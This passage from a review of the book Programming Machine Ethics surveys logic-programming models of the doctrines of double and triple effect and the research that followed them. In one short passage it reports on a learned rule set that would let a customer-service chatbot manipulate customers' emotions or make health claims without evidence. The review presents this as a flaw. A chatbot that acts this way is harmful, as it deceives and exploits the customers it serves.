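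Kamm herself rejects one counterfactual test of intention, on which people intend an effect if they would not have acted without it. The party's hosts would not have held it if their guests weren't going to feel indebted, yet on her view they don't intend the indebtedness. Pereira and Saptawijaya's counterfactuals concern what would have happened, not what the agent would have chosen. But Han and colleagues come close to the test Kamm rejects when they argue that diverting the trolley onto the loop is intentional killing.

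In another of Saptawijaya and Pereira's cases, the man on the looping track is too light to stop the trolley, so the agent pushes a heavy cart onto the track, not knowing that a heavy man is inside. They argue that Triple Effect permits the push, and offer two counterfactuals in support. "If nobody had pushed the cart, the trolley would not have hit him" is true, but "If nobody had pushed the man, the trolley would not have hit him" is false, because the cart carried him onto the track.

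In Loop-Push, a true counterfactual about a push counted against the agent, whereas here it is part of the defence. Both counterfactuals would get the same answers if the agent had known the man was inside, so neither depends on the obvious excuse that the agent didn't know.

The cart also raises the problem of two sufficient causes again. Saptawijaya and Pereira treat hitting the man as a means because the five would have died if the trolley had not hit him. Under the printed rules, however, the five would have lived, because the cart is heavy enough to stop the trolley by itself. Double Effect would then permit the push without Triple Effect. Pereira and Saptawijaya report that they tested the example successfully in QUALM, so the full program may contain something missing from the printed version.

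### Changing facts and changing rules

The cart case extends an earlier one in which fog makes the looping track look straight. On a straight track, the diversion saves the five whether or not the trolley hits anyone, so Double Effect permits it. When the fog lifts, the programmer adds `not foggy`, and the same test forbids the diversion. The agent can defend its earlier decision by using a compound counterfactual to check whether acting differently would have been better, given what it knows now. It would not have been, since the five would have died.

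The moral rule stays the same in the fog example while the facts change. Saptawijaya and Pereira illustrate changing moral rules with a story about a robot that has to rescue a princess by fighting one of two guards, a giant spider or a human ninja. Lopes and Pereira first built the story in ACORDA, in *Prospective Storytelling Agents*. The robot's survival value is 0.4 against the spider and 0.7 against the ninja, and it counts a fight as survivable if the value is above 0.6.

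The program has two rules for attempting the rescue, and updates can switch them on and off. The "utilitarian" rule allows a rescue only if the robot can survive the fight, while the "knight" rule requires one whatever the risk. The princess can also impose her "Gandhi" rule, which forbids killing a human guard.

| Plot | Rules in force | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | The robot does not try to save the princess |
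| 2 | Utilitarian | The robot fights and defeats the ninja |
| 3 | Utilitarian, Gandhi | The robot may not fight the ninja and would not survive the spider, so it gives up |
| 4 | Utilitarian, Gandhi, knight | The robot fights the spider and dies |

The third plot also uses tabling. QUALM has stored "fight the ninja" as its answer from the second plot, but rejects that answer because it conflicts with the princess's condition.

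The "utilitarian" rule is one of self-preservation, since it gives no weight to the ninja's life. The robot only follows whichever rules are switched on, though Saptawijaya and Pereira see the story as a form of Scanlon's moral deliberation, with the princess and the robot exchanging justifications. Lopes and Pereira's original robot could at least compromise. If both guards were human, it broke as few rules and achieved as many goals as it could, so it killed a guard to save the princess.

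## How reviewers and later researchers received the book

Two journals reviewed *Programming Machine Ethics*, and both reviewers praised it. In *Minds and Machines*, Welsh (2016) writes that the book "cuts deeper and broader than any other book yet on the market" and predicts that it will feature prominently if robots ever write the early history of their own ethics. Welsh also notes that it is mostly about programming moral rules into machines, not about deciding what the rules should be.

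Robert Kowalski reviewed the book for *AI & Society* in 2017. In the passages the publisher quotes, he praises Pereira and Saptawijaya for drawing on a huge range of work in philosophy and psychology and for their "well-crafted computer implementations". The publisher chose these passages to promote the book, so they are a poor guide to any reservations Kowalski had.

Kowalski, a founder of logic programming, wrote *Logic for Problem Solving*, which became "the bible of the logic programming community", according to Bundy (2012) in *Review of "Computational Logic and Human Thinking"*. Pereira also reviewed that later book by Kowalski, in *Book review*. Selmer Bringsjord, who wrote the foreword to *Programming Machine Ethics*, also works on the logic side of the field. In 2005, he and two colleagues argued that well-behaved robots should run on formal logics of action, obligation and permissibility.

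Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues think in *Implementations in Machine Ethics* (2020) that machine ethics has split into clusters of researchers who confirm one another's assumptions and seldom talk to outsiders. One cluster translates ethical theories into logic, and Tolmeijer and colleagues include papers by both Pereira and Bringsjord among their examples. Kowalski's review and Bringsjord's foreword are therefore good evidence that specialists in logic admired the book, but weaker evidence that it persuaded anyone else.

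### Where the survey places the work

Tolmeijer and colleagues surveyed 49 papers describing 48 ethical machines. They excluded complete books, so they cite *Programming Machine Ethics* but classify two earlier papers instead. They also excluded simulations of how ethics emerges among artificial agents, a topic close to that of the book's collective part.

Tolmeijer and colleagues classify the first trolley programs, from 2007, as "top-down", because people write the moral theory into the machine and the programs learn nothing from data. They also call the programs a hybrid of two theories in which deontology dominates. This fits how ACORDA works, since it applies the ban on intentional killing before it compares the number of deaths. They could not assign the 2012 paper on uncertainty to any ethical theory, which is understandable because its programs maximise expected utility in one example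 and apply a legal standard of proof in another.

They classify the evaluation in both papers as "face validity", which means that researchers run a few examples and report that the results are as expected. They complain that it is often unclear what "as expected" means and how desirable the results are. The complaint is fair here, because Pereira and Saptawijaya knew the expected verdicts when they wrote the rules. But more than half of the surveyed papers had only an informal evaluation or none at all, and the field has no agreed benchmarks.

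Tolmeijer and colleagues want researchers to build test cases with experts in fields such as medicine. They point out that runaway trolleys are very rare, and that people largely agree about right and wrong in many everyday settings. A care robot could handle trolley cases perfectly and still fail at most of what its patients need.

### Learning the rules from examples

Dyoub, Costantini and Lisi (2019) cite the book in *Towards Ethical Machines Via Logic Programming* and credit Pereira and Saptawijaya with seeing the potential of logic programming for moral machines. They object that the programmer specifies the link between an action and its consequences, which they think the system should infer. They add that each case needs its own program, which is repetitive and can lead to inconsistencies.

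Berreby and colleagues had made much the same complaint about the ACORDA programs in 2015, before the book came out. The first half of the complaint applies less to QUALM, which derives whether a harm was a means from the causal links the programmer writes. The second half still applies, because terror bombing, tactical bombing and the looping track each have a separate program.

Dyoub and colleagues propose a system that learns its moral rules, and they try it on customer service chatbots. It combines answer set programming, a form of logic programming that uses a solver to find consistent sets of conclusions, with inductive logic programming, which learns rules from examples. A trainer enters a customer's question, the chatbot's answer, some facts about the answer and a judgment on whether it was ethical.

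In the first example, the chatbot claims without evidence that a product is a healthy way to lose weight, and the trainer marks the answer as unethical. The system's first rule is that every answer is unethical. After an acceptable answer with supporting evidence, it narrows the rule to answers without evidence. After two more examples, it adds a second rule against spreading false beliefs.

This saves the programmer from foreseeing every case, but it leaves the trainer to make the moral judgments. Dyoub and colleagues write that manipulating customers by stirring up fear or sadness is unethical. Yet the trainer accepts the fourth answer, which exploits emotions without spreading a false belief. The two rules learned by then therefore allow a chatbot to manipulate customers' emotions if it has evidence and spreads no false beliefs.

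A year later, *Logic Programming and Machine Ethics* (Dyoub, Costantini and Lisi, 2020) listed ACORDA, Probabilistic EPA and QUALM among earlier work and did not repeat the objection. Its main argument for logic programming is that people can read the rules and see why a system reached a decision, which is much harder with most machine learning.

### A logic that includes intentions

Bringsjord published a more basic objection the year after his foreword. In *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect*, Govindarajulu and Bringsjord (2017) count Pereira and Saptawijaya's model among the first computational models of the doctrine. They call the modelling "truly excellent" but "insufficiently expressive". Double Effect is partly about what people intend, and they argue that ordinary logic handles mental states badly.

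They use a murder case to illustrate the problem. Suppose a detective knows that the owner of the knife is the killer. Moe owns the knife, but the detective doesn't know that. Ordinary logic lets one replace "the owner of the knife" with "Moe", since they are the same person. If a programmer treats knowledge as an ordinary relation, it follows that the detective knows Moe is the killer, which is false.

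Govindarajulu and Bringsjord use a richer logic, with special operators for what an agent knows, believes, desires, intends and ought to do. Their theorem prover blocks such replacements inside the operators. An action complies with Double Effect if it meets four conditions:

- Nothing already forbids the action.
- Its net benefit is above a set threshold.
- The agent intends at least one good effect and no bad ones.
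- No bad effect is a means to a good one.

They would like to add a fifth condition, that the agent would rather not have to act at all, but they leave it for later because it requires difficult counterfactual reasoning.

The second condition weighs the harm against the good, which QUALM's test does not do. The fourth resembles QUALM's test. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord remove the people and objects involved in the harm from the description of the case, and if the good effect no longer follows, they count the harm as a means to it.

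To show why the third condition matters, they imagine two self-driving cars that each have to hit either a person or a dog. Both hit the dog, but one has learned to like killing dogs and intends to kill it. Their version of Double Effect forbids that car's action and permits the other's. QUALM's test would treat the two actions alike because their causes and effects are the same.

In their simulations, however, intentions make no difference. They ran versions of Bystander and Footbridge with two people in the trolley's path. In both, the program derives the agent's intention from a duty to save the two, so the agent intends only to save them. Throwing the switch meets all four conditions, while pushing the man fails only the fourth, because his death is a means of saving the two. QUALM also checks whether a death is a means, but without representing intentions.

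This is also a problem for their account of Triple Effect. They say it permits harm as a means if the agent does not explicitly intend the harm. Taken literally, that would permit the simulated push, which Kamm's doctrine is meant to rule out. They did not simulate the looping track, the case where Kamm's distinction matters most.

It is also difficult in practice to check whether a machine complies with the doctrine, because this requires access to its intentions and prohibitions. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord accept that a complete black box therefore cannot be verified. One could ask such a machine what it intends, but would have to trust its answer.

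### When either of two causes is enough

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord's fourth condition has the same weakness as QUALM's test, because neither counts a harm as a means if something else would have brought about the same good. Their ban on intended harm could still rule out terror bombing when the bombers' country also hit a military target, but only if the program includes the bombers' intentions.

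In *Action Languages Based Actual Causality for Computational Ethics*, Sarmiento, Inoue and colleagues (2022) deal with the problem by changing the definition of a cause. In their example, two factories discharge wastewater into a lake that supplies a village. One makes speakers and the other medicines, and the medicine factory's treatment plant has broken down. Either discharge alone would leave the village without drinking water.

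If the speaker factory and the medicine factory discharge at once, the village loses its water, and it would have lost it even if one of them had stayed shut. Neither factory is therefore a cause under a test based only on whether the harm would have happened anyway. Sarmiento and colleagues reject that result and use a test from the legal scholar Richard Wright, under which something is a cause if it is a necessary part of a set of actual conditions that was sufficient for the outcome.

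Each discharge is a necessary part of one such set, so both factories caused the harm. If the speaker factory discharges first and makes the water unusable, it alone caused the harm. Sarmiento and colleagues translated this definition into answer set programming and proved the translation sound and complete, so the program finds every cause that meets the definition and no others.

Wright's test also gives a better answer when a country carries out both a terror bombing and a tactical bombing. The civilian deaths are enough to terrify the enemy into ending the war, so they count as a cause of peace even though the tactical bombing would have ended it anyway.

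But the test can also rule out too much if every helpful harm counts as a means. A purely tactical raid might destroy its target, which would have been enough to end the war, and also kill civilians nearby, whose deaths happen to terrify the enemy. The deaths are again a cause of peace, although the bombers never relied on them. Double Effect should not forbid this raid merely because an unwanted side effect turned out to be useful. Sarmiento and colleagues separate the factual question of causation from questions of responsibility, so a full program would still need to consider the bombers' intentions.

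They take little notice of Pereira and Saptawijaya in discussing earlier work. They write that, with a few exceptions, existing programs have no mechanism for establishing causes. They don't list QUALM among the exceptions, although its counterfactuals are such a mechanism. Their list of earlier formalisations of Double Effect includes work by Berreby and colleagues and by Govindarajulu and Bringsjord, but not by Pereira and Saptawijaya.

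### QUALM and the second book

In March 2016, InterProlog added support for QUALM to its programming tool, Prolog Studio. *Welcoming "Programming Machine Ethics"* (2016) lists an easy installer, a menu of examples, warnings in the editor and diagrams of how the rules call one another. QUALM is also open source, although Tolmeijer and colleagues found that researchers in the field rarely publish their code.

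InterProlog gives no figures for how many people used it. The later researchers used other tools. Dyoub and colleagues and Sarmiento and colleagues used answer set programming, while Govindarajulu and Bringsjord used their own theorem prover.

Pereira went on to write *Machine Ethics: From Machine Morals to the Machinery of Morality* (2020) with António Barata Lopes. The later book has a wider scope, including AI's effects on society and which moral values people should teach machines, and is partly for readers without technical training. White (2020), in *Pereira book review*, suggests it may appeal to policy makers as well as people interested in machine ethics.

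The book seems to have had little direct influence on research in 2025 and 2026, including work that combines language models with logic programs. Such a combination would suit the book's methods, since a language model could turn a written description of a case into rules for QUALM to evaluate. Someone would still have to check the rules, because one misplaced causal link can reverse QUALM's verdict.

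### Objections to building moral machines

Some critics doubt that anyone should build machines that reason about morality. In *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents*, van Wynsberghe and Robbins (2018) examine the usual arguments for building them: that they would prevent harm, earn public trust, prevent immoral use, reason better than people do and improve our understanding of morality.

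Pereira and Saptawijaya's work supports the last of these most. Their thought experiments provide little evidence about whether a moral robot would prevent harm or deserve trust. But anyone who writes a doctrine as a program has to settle questions that a philosopher can leave vague, such as whether a harm can be a means if the goal didn't depend on it. They can learn from this without putting the program in charge of anything.

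Defenders of moral machines have replied that we should ask whether each kind is appropriate for a given setting and purpose, rather than accept or reject them all together. For example, a program that helps philosophers compare doctrines raises few of the worries that an autonomous weapon does.

Tolmeijer and colleagues address a narrower proposal, that machines should not act on their own where people disagree about what is right. They argue that doing nothing is also a moral choice, and that keeping autonomous cars off the roads would give up the chance to prevent many accidents.

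Another objection draws on the Australian philosopher Raimond Gaita. On this view, a moral dilemma is a problem for the particular person who faces it, and the force of a moral claim depends partly on the life of the person who makes it. A logic program gives the same verdict on anyone who meets the same conditions, so it could offer only a shallow imitation of ethics. Many philosophers would consider that consistency a virtue. The objection is also weaker against decision support, which Tolmeijer and colleagues suggest as an alternative to autonomous machines, because a person would still make the decision even if the program set out the options or recommended one.
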